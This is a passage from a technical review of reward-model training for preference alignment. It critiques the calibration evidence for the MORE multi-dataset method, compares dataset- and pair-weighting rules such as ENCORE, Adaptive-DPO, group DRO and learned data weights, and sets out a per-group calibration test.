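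In the final experiments with Pythia-1.4B, pooled training and MORE both scored 64.57% on Harmless. Pooled training had improved by 12 points between the two versions and MORE by less than 3. The early baseline seems to have been poorly tuned, though several settings changed, so the learning rate may not be the whole explanation. The 2022 comparisons of multi-task methods also suggested that poorly tuned baselines can produce favourable results for adaptive weights.

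The early version also included a baseline, dropped from the final one, that trained on the five datasets one after another. With Harmless last, this baseline had an accuracy of 62.46% and an ECE of 0.076, compared with 62.35% and 0.074 for MORE. Zeng and colleagues objected that someone has to find the right order. That is a reasonable objection, but there aren't many orders worth trying when one dataset is obviously unusual.

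Two unresolved problems make the early results hard to use. The accuracies labelled as untrained Pythia-1.4B's on the five test sets are identical to those the final paper lists for untrained LLaMa2-7B, so one of the labels is probably wrong. Zeng and colleagues also wrote that MORE needed an additional setting, α, which they fixed at 0.5 and promised to study. In the published code, α is the momentum setting and is now 0.99, but the final paper doesn't include the promised study.

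### Are Helpful and Harmless the shared preferences?

Zeng and colleagues emphasise the calibration gain on Helpful and Harmless. The table gives the average ECE on these two test sets. It also gives the average on the other three, calculated from the overall figures on the assumption that overall ECE is the unweighted mean of all five.

| Base model | Test sets | Separate models | Pooled training | MORE |
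|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | Helpful and Harmless | 0.0187 | 0.0177 | 0.0109 |
| | Other three | 0.048 | 0.078 | 0.053 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Helpful and Harmless | 0.0124 | 0.0145 | 0.0078 |
| | Other three | 0.049 | 0.066 | 0.056 |
| LLaMa2-7B | Helpful and Harmless | 0.0153 | 0.0284 | 0.0143 |
| | Other three | 0.045 | 0.076 | 0.067 |

On Helpful and Harmless, MORE did better than models trained on each dataset alone, but it did worse on the other three datasets. Zeng and colleagues explain this by saying that the datasets share preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, which MORE captures. At 7B, however, the ECE scores on Helpful were nearly identical, at 0.0080 for MORE and 0.0081 for the separate model.

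The explanation is also close to circular. Helpful and Harmless are two of the five training datasets and come from a single annotation project, so a model can be well calibrated on them without learning anything they share with the other three. The cross-dataset tests suggest that Harmless has the least in common with the other four. In the early version, a model trained on Helpful scored the chosen answer higher in only 36% of Harmless comparisons, which is worse than guessing.

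A sixth dataset, kept out of training, would have been a better test, as would test pairs on which the separate models all agree. Zeng and colleagues separated out such pairs in the early version of the paper, but used the split to examine margin sizes, and dropped it from the final version.

The researchers tested whether adding datasets helps. They started with Helpful and Harmless, then added OASST1, WebGPT and Summarize in turn. The expected calibration error (ECE) on Helpful and Harmless fell as the number of datasets grew, which they took as proof that MORE makes use of the additional preferences. For the 7B models, all the ECEs lay between about 0.012 and 0.018, and the model trained on all five datasets had an ECE of 0.0143, so the fall was at most about 0.004. Chance alone produces calibration errors of around 0.015 on test sets of this size.

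Even if the fall is real, it could have a simpler explanation. Helpful and Harmless supply the whole loss when there are two datasets, but only two-fifths of it when there are five with roughly equal weights. The model therefore trains less hard on these two, which could change the size of its margins whatever the added datasets contain. Running pooled training on two, three, four and five datasets would have distinguished the two explanations, but Zeng and colleagues report that baseline only for all five.

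### Do the margins explain the calibration gain?

Zeng and colleagues say that ordinary training leads to "over-rewarding", meaning extreme margins on some pairs, and that MORE prevents it. Their evidence is a count of unusually large margins on the Helpful and Harmless test sets. These are the average sizes on Helpful, for pairs that the model ranked correctly and for pairs that it ranked wrongly:

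| Base model | Correct, pooled | Correct, MORE | Wrong, pooled | Wrong, MORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.628 | 0.596 | −0.437 | −0.423 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.624 | 0.640 | −0.417 | −0.451 |
| LLaMa2-7B | 1.054 | 0.806 | −0.734 | −0.552 |

At 7B, MORE's large margins, both positive and negative, were about a quarter smaller than the pooled model's. Temperature scaling, which here would mean dividing all the pooled model's scores by 1.3, could have much the same effect, but the paper doesn't include that baseline. At 2.8B, the large margins grew slightly under MORE, yet its reported ECE on Helpful still fell from 0.0147 to 0.0109, so smaller margins can't explain the better calibration at both sizes.

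A more serious problem is that the margins and the ECEs seem incompatible. On Helpful, the 7B MORE model's unusually large margins averaged 0.806 on correct pairs and −0.552 on wrong ones, so its typical margins must have been smaller in magnitude. Margins of 0.806 and 0.552 correspond to confidences of 0.69 and 0.63, which means average confidence over the test set cannot have been higher than 0.68. Accuracy was 71.9%, and the ECE is never smaller than the gap between overall accuracy and average confidence. It should therefore be at least 0.04, but the reported ECE is 0.008.

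The same calculation for Pythia-2.8B on Harmless gives a minimum ECE of about 0.03 for both methods, but the reported ECEs are lower, at 0.0143 for pooled training and 0.0047 for MORE. Perhaps Zeng and colleagues measured margins and calibration on different scales, or their code computes ECE differently from the formula in the paper. If the margins are right and the sigmoid converts them to probabilities in the usual way, these models were underconfident, and shrinking their margins would make calibration worse. A bin-by-bin plot of accuracy against confidence would show whether they were underconfident, and would be worth making from the published code before relying on the ECEs.

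Even a correctly measured fall in ECE can come from making a model worse. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that adding noise to the training labels of reward models based on Llama2-7B-chat lowered their ECE on a standard benchmark. This makes sense for an overconfident model, because the noise lowers its confidence without adding any information about the answers. If 90% of people prefer an answer, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.20. If 20% of the labels are then flipped at random, the observed rate drops to 74% and the best margin drops to 1.05.

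### The alignment test

Zeng and colleagues tested whether the reward models led to better chatbots by using each one to fine-tune Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following version of the first LLaMA model. They used rejection sampling, with four answers to each prompt from the Helpful and Harmless training sets. GPT-4 then compared answers from the model fine-tuned using MORE with answers from the model fine-tuned using the pooled reward model. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a split verdict counted as a tie.

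| Reward model | MORE preferred | Tie | Pooled preferred | Perplexity on Helpful, pooled → MORE | Perplexity on Harmless, pooled → MORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 44% | 22% | 34% | 15.30 → 12.68 | 8.22 → 8.42 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 45% | 21% | 34% | 16.76 → 13.14 | 8.42 → 10.29 |
| LLaMa2-7B | 45% | 23% | 32% | 16.93 → 11.97 | 8.69 → 9.96 |

Leaving out ties, GPT-4 chose MORE's version 56% to 58% of the time. This is the paper's best evidence that adaptive weighting helps, and it's encouraging that the result holds at all three sizes. But Zeng and colleagues do not report how many prompts they used. With 300 prompts, a lead of 10 percentage points would be about two standard errors. They also appear to have fine-tuned Alpaca only once per reward model.

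Perplexity is lower when a model gives a higher probability to a set of texts. The texts here are presumably the preferred answers in the test data. Compared with pooled training, MORE improved perplexity on Helpful and worsened it on Harmless at every size. All the fine-tuned models did better on Harmless than the original Alpaca, whose perplexities were 15.48 on Helpful and 12.71 on Harmless.

So MORE may have made the chatbot more helpful but somewhat less harmless. GPT-4's verdicts could have shown whether this happened, because it judged the two qualities under separate instructions, but the paper combines the verdicts into a single set of percentages. The helpfulness instructions also called for "abundant" information, which might favour longer answers, and the paper doesn't compare the answers' lengths.

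Perplexity may not be a good guide to the quality of a reward model here. Under pooled training, accuracy on Helpful and Harmless rose from 64.8% with the smallest reward model to 72.4% with the 7B one, but the resulting chatbot's perplexity on Helpful got worse. With the two larger reward models, that perplexity was worse than the original Alpaca's.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the better chatbots to the reward models' lower ECE. As evidence, they fine-tuned Alpaca with each of the 7B reward models trained on two to five datasets, and had GPT-4 compare the results with a version of Alpaca fine-tuned directly on the preferred human-labelled answers. Reward models with lower ECE gave higher win rates, but this is very weak evidence of a correlation because there were only four win rates, all between about 47.9% and 48.6%. If the comparisons were independent, a difference of 0.7 points would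 need about 40,000 prompts per model to reach two standard errors, and the Helpful and Harmless test sets have 4,664 between them.

Differences in ECE could not have directly caused the improvement, because best-of-four selection uses only the ranking of the rewards, not their size. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would have been the natural way to test for a benefit from calibration. Zeng and colleagues planned to run reinforcement learning in the early version of the paper, but the final version has only the best-of-four experiments, and they list this as a limitation.

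### Replications and follow-ups

No one seems to have independently replicated MORE or used it as a baseline in a later paper. By April 2025, the GitHub repository for its code, published by dunzeng, had only 16 stars and no public forks.

In a follow-up, *ACE-RLHF*, Rahman, Kumar and colleagues (2025) adopted the idea that ECE predicts how good the final model will be. They built chatbots that help programming students by asking questions instead of correcting their code. They combined two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3, with two ways of using a reward model, and measured how closely the chatbots' questions matched those of human instructors using Rouge-L, where a higher score means more overlapping text.

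| System | ECE | Rouge-L, basic problems | Rouge-L, competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, reinforcement learning | 12.1% | 18.5 | 8.1 |
| GPT-3.5, reinforcement learning | 24.5% | 15.7 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3, best-of-n | 28.0% | 14.0 | 9.0 |
| GPT-3.5, best-of-n | 32.5% | 12.8 | 25.5 |

On basic problems, the four systems rank in order of ECE, with the lowest ECE performing best. On competition problems, the system with the highest ECE did best and the one with the lowest did worst. GPT-3.5 with best-of-n was also well ahead on the basic problems when ten students judged the questions by hand, scoring 81.6 against 47.8 for Llama-3 with reinforcement learning. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation seemed weaker on the harder problems. The systems differ in language model and training method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of calibration, and it doesn't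 test adaptive weights.

*A Tale of Two Problems* (2026), a later paper on weighting data for reward models, tests a different multi-objective method and reports each objective's loss with a standard error over five runs. Five runs each of MORE and pooled training on Pythia-1.4B, the smallest model size, would not take much compute. They would show whether the reported fall in ECE from 0.0541 to 0.0364 is larger than the variation between runs. Applying temperature scaling to both models would show whether any of that fall remains.

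## Other rules for weighting datasets

Minimum-norm weighting computes dataset weights from gradients. Other rules base them on how consistent the ratings or labels are, how badly the model fits each group, or how each pair affects performance on a trusted set of target pairs. These rules can give the same dataset very different weights.

### Weighting by agreement

The obvious way to learn what people agree on is to measure agreement and give more weight where it is higher. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this for a reward model that judges safety. The model rates each answer on ten safety rules, such as "Prevention of Discrimination", and the reward is a weighted average of these ratings. The weights apply to the ratings rather than to losses, so changing them requires no retraining.

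The training data came from about 70,000 pairs in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. A language model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, rated every answer on every rule, and the researchers calculated the entropy $H_k$ of each rule's ratings. Entropy is zero if all answers get the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. The weight of rule k is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}},$$

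with τ set to 2 by default. This is a mild correction: a rule with an entropy of 1 gets 1.65 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 2.

The justification is empirical. Across the ten rules, a rule's entropy had a correlation of −0.93 with its accuracy at picking the answer people preferred. On the safety part of RewardBench, ENCORE scored 88.5%, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights from a small trained network. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five categories, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. No other category improved by more than two points. With a different starting model, ENCORE scored 83.1%, random weights 80.6% and equal weights 77.7%, so equal weights were a weak baseline there.

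The entropy in ENCORE measures how much one AI judge's ratings vary from answer to answer, not how much people disagree. If the judge gave every answer the same rating under some rule, that rule would have zero entropy and get the largest weight, even though its ratings could never tell two answers apart. A perfect rule, under which every chosen answer was rated 1 and every rejected answer 0, would have an entropy of 0.69. Low entropy therefore can't be what makes a rule accurate, and a correlation found in ten rules may not hold for others. Li and colleagues also prove that a "maximally entropic" rule gets almost no weight if the weights are set by training, but they assume that preferred answers don't get higher ratings under such a rule. That isn't always true, because ratings can be spread evenly over the scale and still be higher for the preferred answer in every pair.

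ENCORE may remove some of the judge's noise, but it does not measure whether annotators disagree. It suits a developer who has many automatic ratings of uneven quality and no preference labels to spare for tuning the weights.

Someone could apply the same formula to annotator groups, using the entropy of each group's choices. In the running example, where 90% of group A and 30% of group B prefer the first answer, the entropies are 0.33 and 0.61. With τ at 2, the weights are 0.54 for A and 0.46 for B, and with τ at 0.2 they are 0.81 and 0.19. But these weights depend only on agreement within each group, so a group that unanimously held a view everyone else rejected would get the most weight.

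Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, weight individual pairs instead, and reduce the influence of those with unusual labels. Their method, Adaptive-DPO, trains an image generator with a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO needs no separate reward model, because it trains the generator itself on preference pairs and uses the change in log-probability since the start of training in place of a reward. Let ℓ be the resulting margin for the chosen image over the rejected one. Adaptive-DPO computes ℓ with M versions of the model, the current one and averages of its earlier states, and then calculates

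$$c = 1-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma(\rho\,\ell_m), \qquad s = \mathrm{variance\ of\ the\ }\ell_m, \qquad W = \frac{1}{1+k\,c\,s}.$$

Here c is large if the versions disagree with the label, s is large if they disagree with each other, ρ and k are constants, and W is the pair's weight. The paper's names for c and s are "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", but the "annotators" are versions of the model.

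The formula multiplies the two quantities, so both must be large to mark a pair as a minority sample, although Zhang and colleagues write that a large value of either is enough. Suppose there are two versions of the model, with ρ at 15 and k at 10, as for the paper's smaller model. If both versions give a margin of −0.2, the variance is zero and the pair keeps its full weight, even though both predict the opposite of the label. If the margins are −0.4 and 0, the weight drops to 0.63. The rule therefore acts mainly on pairs for which the model's prediction keeps changing.

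The researchers count both mistakes and unusual tastes as minority samples and treat both as harmful, which is a problem in one of their own examples. For the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat", they asked 25 people to choose between two images. Eighteen preferred the one that the dataset's annotator had rejected, but seven agreed with the annotator, so the label was hardly a mistake.

The main experiment trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset of 959,000 image preferences, with some of the labels flipped at random. The table gives the results on ImageReward, a learned measure of image quality. The model scored −0.15 on this measure before this training.

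| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Adaptive-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | 0.31 |

Random flips are pure noise, so the lower rows show that the method tolerates noise. The gain without flips could come from ignoring mistakes, ignoring minority tastes, or both. ImageReward scores don't show which, because ImageReward is a model of pooled human preferences, and a generator that ignored minority tastes would probably score well on it. A better test would add a group of annotators with a consistent but unusual taste and check whether the trained model still predicted their choices.

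The gain was smaller on SDXL, a larger model, at 0.95 against 0.87. It also depended on the formula for the weight. A version that used a sigmoid instead of the fraction scored 0.07 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, below ordinary DPO. Adaptive-DPO suits data where most disagreements are mistakes, such as judgements of whether an image matches its prompt, but it is a poor choice for data about contested values.

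### Worst-group weighting

Other rules do the reverse and raise the weight of whichever group the model fits worst. The standard version is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the largest per-group loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_i L_i(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{\lambda} \sum_{i=1}^{K}\lambda_i L_i(\theta).$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the largest loss. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as a game in which one player picks the model to lower the weighted loss and the other picks the weights to raise it.

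Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found in early experiments on classifiers that the group DRO objective alone often isn't enough to improve accuracy on the worst group (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*). One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background usually matched the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. Ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy overall but 60.0% on the worst group. On a second task, recognising hair colour in photographs of faces, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% on the worst group.

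A large network can fit every training example, so each group's training loss ends up close to zero and reweighting the losses changes very little. The remedy was to stop the network from fitting the data perfectly. With a strong penalty on large parameters, group DRO reached 84.6% on the worst group of birds and 86.7% on the worst group of faces, while ordinary training with the same penalty reached 21.3% and 37.8%. Stopping training early raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy about as much, to 86.0% on the birds and 88.3% on the faces, but its average accuracy on the birds fell from 97.4% to 93.2%. For a reward model, this is a reason to train for few epochs and to watch each group's loss on held-out pairs.

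*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to preference data. Its method, GRPO, is unrelated to the reinforcement learning algorithm of the same name. The method trains the language model directly, as DPO does, but the weights would work the same way for a reward model. Each step goes as follows.

1. Draw a pair at random from all N pairs, and note its group g, which has $N_g$ pairs.
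2. Compute the pair's loss ℓ and multiply the group's weight $\lambda_g$ by $\exp(\eta N\ell/N_g)$, where η is a step size.
3. Rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Update the model on the pair's loss multiplied by $\lambda_g N/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ corrects for group size. Training draws a group with a tenth of the data a tenth as often, but each draw counts ten times as much. Before rescaling, the logarithm of each group's weight therefore rises at each step by an average of η times the group's loss, whatever the group's size. However, small groups' weights move in large jumps, each based on a single pair.

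In their main experiment on real data, Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned language models on global opinion data, with pairs divided into groups. Compared with ordinary training, their method improved results for the worst-performing groups and reduced the differences in loss between groups. However, they also added the group's identity to each prompt, so the model could learn different answers for different groups. A reward model that gives a response the same score for everyone can't do this and has to compromise between groups.

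This example applies the rule to two groups with losses of 0.4 and 0.9, starting from equal weights with η set to 1. It assumes for now that the losses stay the same and that each update uses both groups' average losses. The last column shows minimum-norm weights for the same groups.

| Updates | Worst-group weights (loss 0.4 / loss 0.9) | Minimum-norm weights (loss 0.4 / loss 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
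| 1 | 0.38 / 0.62 | 0.76 / 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.27 / 0.73 | 0.76 / 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.18 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.08 / 0.92 | 0.76 / 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.76 / 0.24 |

The minimum-norm weights depend on gradients, so calculating them requires some assumptions. If all pairs within a group have the same loss, the model gives the labels a probability of 0.67 in one group and 0.41 in the other, and the derivatives of the loss with respect to the margin have sizes 0.33 and 0.59. If the two groups' gradients are also perpendicular and differ in length only because of these derivatives, the weights are inversely proportional to the squares of the derivatives.

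Minimum-norm weighting therefore favours the group that the model already fits well, and worst-group weighting favours the group it fits less well. Worst-group weights also accumulate, so a constant difference in loss eventually gives one group nearly all the weight. A smaller η only delays this. With η = 0.01, reaching the weights in the last row would take 1,000 updates. In real training, the extra weight should reduce the higher loss, and the weights settle once the two losses are equal.

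### What the worst-group rule counts as shared

Equal losses are not always a good compromise. In the running example, weights of 1/3 for group A and 2/3 for group B give both groups a loss of 0.69. The predicted probability is then 0.5, so the reward model scores the two answers equally.

If the predicted probability of the first answer is above 0.5, the group that prefers that answer least often has the highest loss. If it is below 0.5, the group that prefers that answer most often does. Minimising the largest loss therefore gives a prediction of 0.5 whenever at least one group prefers each answer, however many groups are on each side. If all groups prefer the same answer, the prediction matches the least certain group. For example, if one group prefers the first answer 90% of the time and another 60%, the prediction is 0.6 and the second group gets all the weight.

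Like minimum-norm weighting, worst-group weighting counts a preference on a single pair as shared only if all groups hold it. But the two rules can lead to different predicted probabilities. If the model starts at 0.2, minimum-norm weighting raises the probability to 0.3, group B's own rate, and stops there because any further rise would increase B's loss. Worst-group weighting continues to 0.5. Across a whole dataset, worst-group weighting is less strict because it compares average losses, and a group can lose on some pairs while gaining on others.

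With the compromise at 0.5, A's loss is 0.37 higher than with its own reward model, and B's is only 0.08 higher. The rule favours B because B's members disagree with each other, which raises their loss under any model. A developer could correct for this by subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss before comparing the groups. The prediction would then be 0.62, and each group's loss would be 0.21 above its lowest achievable value.

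### Why it can chase a noisy dataset

The same flaw is much worse when a dataset is labelled carelessly. If the labels are random, no reward model can get the loss on new pairs below 0.69. If another dataset has a loss of 0.4 and η is 0.01, the random dataset has 95% of the weight after 1,000 updates. The model can learn nothing useful from the random labels, and it learns less and less from the other dataset.

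Subtracting the lowest achievable loss helps here too. The developer can estimate it by training a separate reward model on each dataset and measuring its loss on held-out pairs. For random labels the estimate is about 0.69, so the subtraction leaves almost nothing to raise the dataset's weight. The estimate is less reliable for small groups, because a model trained on only a few hundred pairs has a high held-out loss even if the group's preferences are clear. Subtracting that loss would make the group seem better served than it is.

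Sagawa and colleagues favour small groups by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. A group with 100 examples would have $C/10$ added to its loss, and a group with 10,000 would have $C/100$. They did this because models generalise less well on small groups. In the bird experiment, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test images for the smallest group, but by 1.0 for the largest. The adjustment makes sense if the small group's labels are reliable, but otherwise it gives even more weight to noise.

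More groups also require more data. Bai and colleagues develop a method that can sample a different number of groups in each round, which is useful if annotators are not always available. For convex losses, the number of samples it needs to get within ε of the lowest possible worst-group loss grows in proportion to $m\log m/\epsilon^2$, where m is the number of groups. Going from 5 groups to 50 multiplies the number of samples by about 24.

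Worst-group weighting suits a developer who has a few well-defined groups with reliable labels and would accept a lower average to help the group that does worst. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too conservative, and explore a compromise between the worst-group loss and the average loss. MaxMin-RLHF learns separate rewards for different groups and applies a similar worst-case objective when it trains the language model.

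### Robust training without group labels

For datasets with anonymous labels, some methods find the worst-case reweighting of the individual pairs. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) choose the weights within each training batch that give the highest weighted loss, while moving at most a fraction ρ of the total weight away from an equal split.

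In a batch of ten pairs, each pair starts with a weight of 0.1. With ρ at 0.2, the weights of the two pairs with the lowest losses drop to zero, and the weight of the pair with the highest loss rises to 0.3. With ρ at 1, that pair gets all the weight.

The researchers trained reward models from Gemma-2B on 400,000 pairs from public datasets and tested them on RewardBench. The ranges are standard errors over five runs.

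| ρ | Average accuracy | Reasoning | Harder chat questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 45.0 ± 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 44.3 ± 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 42.5 ± 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 ± 4.0 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 33.5 ± 3.7 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 ± 8.7 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 32.3 ± 7.5 |

The best average is 0.6 points above ordinary training, which is within the noise, and results improved on reasoning but worsened on the harder chat questions. Accuracy collapsed when ρ was above 0.2, probably because the pair with the highest loss in a batch is often mislabelled or ambiguous, so with a large ρ the model trains mostly on bad data.

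In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) say that their approach, unlike that of Ramesh and colleagues, needs no groups. One of their two methods, KLDPO, weights each pair in proportion to $\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$, where $\ell_i$ is the pair's loss. With τ at 1, two pairs with losses of 0.4 and 0.9 would get weights of 0.38 and 0.62, as in the first row of the earlier table. But KLDPO calculates the weights afresh each time, so they don't accumulate.

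In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 on preferences from a simulated judge that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then tested it with judges that increasingly rewarded anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the test judge was similar to the training judge but got worse as the judge changed, while KLDPO remained stable. In another experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model scored 0.75 on an instruction-following test after KLDPO and 0.62 after DPO, but its score on a multistep reasoning test fell from 0.44 to 0.36.

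Some of these runs set τ as low as 0.005. At that value, the formula gives one pair 22,000 times the weight of another whose loss is 0.05 lower. Label quality may explain why this didn't cause a collapse like the one Mandal and colleagues saw. For the Llama models, Xu and colleagues had a reward model score ten answers to each prompt, and paired the best with the worst. A high loss on such a pair probably means the model still has something to learn. These methods suit developers whose data has few labelling errors and who expect users' preferences to differ from those in the training set but don't know how.

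Adaptive-DPO tends to reduce the weight of surprising labels, while the robust methods in this section raise it. The loss on one pair can't show whether its weight should go down or up, because a mistake and a sincere minority view look the same. Knowing which group each pair belongs to helps, because mistakes partly average out within a group. If 10% of the preference labels in every group are random, all the groups' losses rise, whereas a consistent difference in values mainly raises the losses of groups that hold the less common view.

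### Weighting by effect on a target set

The learned weights of Driss and colleagues, which came up earlier as an example of weights with a target, depend on how each pair affects the loss on a small, trusted set. After training with the current weights, the method updates them by

$$w_i \leftarrow \max\!\Big(0,\; w_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{target}}}{\partial w_i}\Big).$$

To compute the derivative, the method has to differentiate through the training process itself. For a single step of gradient descent it is simply

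$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{target}}}{\partial w_i} = -\,\alpha\; g_i\cdot g_{\mathrm{target}},$$

where α is the learning rate, $g_i$ is the gradient of the pair's loss and $g_{\mathrm{target}}$ is the gradient of the target loss after the step. A pair gains weight if its gradient points in roughly the same direction as the target's.

Minimum-norm weighting came to a halt on the three dataset gradients (1, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). With the same gradients, a target gradient of (1, 0) raises the weights of the first two datasets and lowers the weight of the third. If the target gradient is (−1, 0), the third dataset gains all the influence, even though the other two gradients point the opposite way.

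The researchers found that looking only one step ahead worked much worse, so they usually differentiate through 5–10% of a training run at a time. This takes a lot of computation. With 77,000 training pairs and a model of half a billion parameters, the method needed about 58 GPU-hours to outperform every method they tested that used less computation.

For their main comparison, they trained on the 155,577 pairs from Arena and measured loss on held-out pairs about science, mathematics and coding (STEM). They compared learned weights with selection methods, which estimate how much each pair helps on the target set and discard the least helpful. Learned weights reached a loss of 0.578, about 15% below unweighted training. The best selection method, TRAK, reached 0.619 by keeping 90% of the pairs. (The figure of 0.5572 given earlier comes from a separate run.) Learned weights also gave a lower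 loss on three other training sets, by 0.025 to 0.033. Each selection result comes from a single run, but learned weights did better on all four training sets, so the difference is unlikely to be luck.

When another method, TracIn, kept only 10% of the pairs, the loss rose to 1.74, far worse than guessing. People had preferred the shorter answer in 80.6% of the pairs it kept, compared with 40.3% in the full data. Learned weights could pick up a similar bias, so comparing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers before and after weighting would be a useful check.

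The method is good at finding bad data if the target set is clean. Driss and colleagues mixed in 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, and the method lowered the weights on these examples. They also tried labels from an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with the human labels 68% of the time. Adding 110,000 AI-labelled pairs to 45,000 human-labelled ones made the reward model worse without weights, but with weights the combination did better than either source alone.

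The main statistical risk is overfitting. With a target set of 3,000 pairs and a separate weight for each of the 155,577 training pairs, the first few updates reduced the loss on held-out pairs, but later ones raised it. Calculating each weight from the text of the pair, using a formula with 4,609 parameters, did about as well and could also assign weights to new pairs. A developer with five datasets could reduce the number of parameters to five by learning one weight per dataset.

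### Who chooses the target

In these experiments, the researchers used a STEM target, with labels from qualified annotators and correctness checks, and another called Expert, which came from Arena's users. Arena selected the Expert data for its sophisticated, specialised prompts, which make up about 5.5% of Arena's preference data.

This works well for mathematics, where qualified people mostly agree and the crowd may be wrong. For values, it moves the disagreement from the training data to the target set. A view gains weight if the target labels support it and loses weight if they contradict it, however common it is in the training data. The result is a consensus only if the target set already represents one. A developer could show the same pairs to people from every group and build the target set from those on which all or most of the groups agree. That would define the shared preference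 openly, but it requires new labels and leaves out the contested cases.

Weights can also be chosen to optimise a target other than average loss. In one experiment, Driss and colleagues chose them to make the reward model rank language models in the same order as people did. The rank correlation rose from 0.541 to 0.625, while training directly on the ranking objective gave only 0.325. A developer could similarly choose weights that minimise the largest group loss on a held-out target set. This would still need reliable labels from each group, but memorising a small group's training pairs would not count as an improvement, because the weights would depend on held-out performance.

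The table compares the rules.

| Rule | Information needed | Who gains weight | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENCORE | An AI judge's ratings on each scoring rule | Scoring rules whose ratings vary little | A scoring rule that rates every answer the same gets the most weight |
| Adaptive-DPO | Several versions of the model from the same training run | Pairs whose labels the model predicts confidently and consistently | It suppresses minority tastes along with mistakes |
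| Worst-group weighting | A group label for every pair | The group with the highest loss | A dataset with random labels takes over |
| Robust training without groups | Only the preference pairs | Pairs with high losses | The model trains mostly on mislabelled pairs |
| Learned data weights | A trusted target set and considerable computation | Pairs that reduce the target loss | The weights overfit the target set or reproduce its makers' views |

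## Testing calibration for each group

A reward model trained with any weighting rule can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for every group. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs from group C and 1,000 from group D, and the model's confidence is 0.8 on every pair. If it picks the preferred answer 90% of the time for C and 70% for D, its confidence matches its average accuracy of 80% but is too low for C and too high for D.

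| Test pairs | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Log loss if confidence matched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group C | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.362 | 0.325 |
| Group D | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.639 | 0.611 |
| Pooled | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.468 |

The pooled ECE is zero because the model is underconfident about C and overconfident about D by the same amount, so the miscalibration appears only in the separate rows.

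### Measuring each group

A per-group test could go like this.

1. Before training, hold out pairs from every group. Split by prompt, so that no prompt appears in both the training and test sets. Hold out a second, smaller set for fitting corrections such as temperature scaling.
2. For each group, subtract accuracy from average confidence and keep the sign. A positive gap means overconfidence.
3. Compute each group's ECE, with the same bins and the same number of pairs for every group.
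4. Compute each group's log loss, and compare it with the log loss of a reward model trained on that group alone, since raw losses are not comparable between groups.
5. Resample the prompts with replacement about 1,000 times and recompute the gap and the log loss each time. The spread of the results gives the error bars.

Log loss here is the Bradley–Terry training loss on held-out pairs. It is a proper score, so a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label (1 or 0), is also proper. ECE is not, and Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, point out that a predictor can have an ECE of zero by giving every item the same base rate. For preference pairs in random order, that predictor outputs 0.5 for every pair. Its output contains no information about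 the answers, as its log loss of 0.693 shows.

ECE also depends on what counts as the right label. Baan and colleagues argued in 2022 that ECE is ill-defined when annotators disagree, because there is no single correct label to check against. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) keeps ECE but measures it against the label of one randomly drawn annotator, and adds the Brier score and log loss. If 70% of a group prefers A and the test set records only the majority vote, a model that correctly predicts 0.7 will match the label every time and appear underconfident by 0.3. Test sets should therefore keep each annotator's label.

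### Small groups look worse than they are

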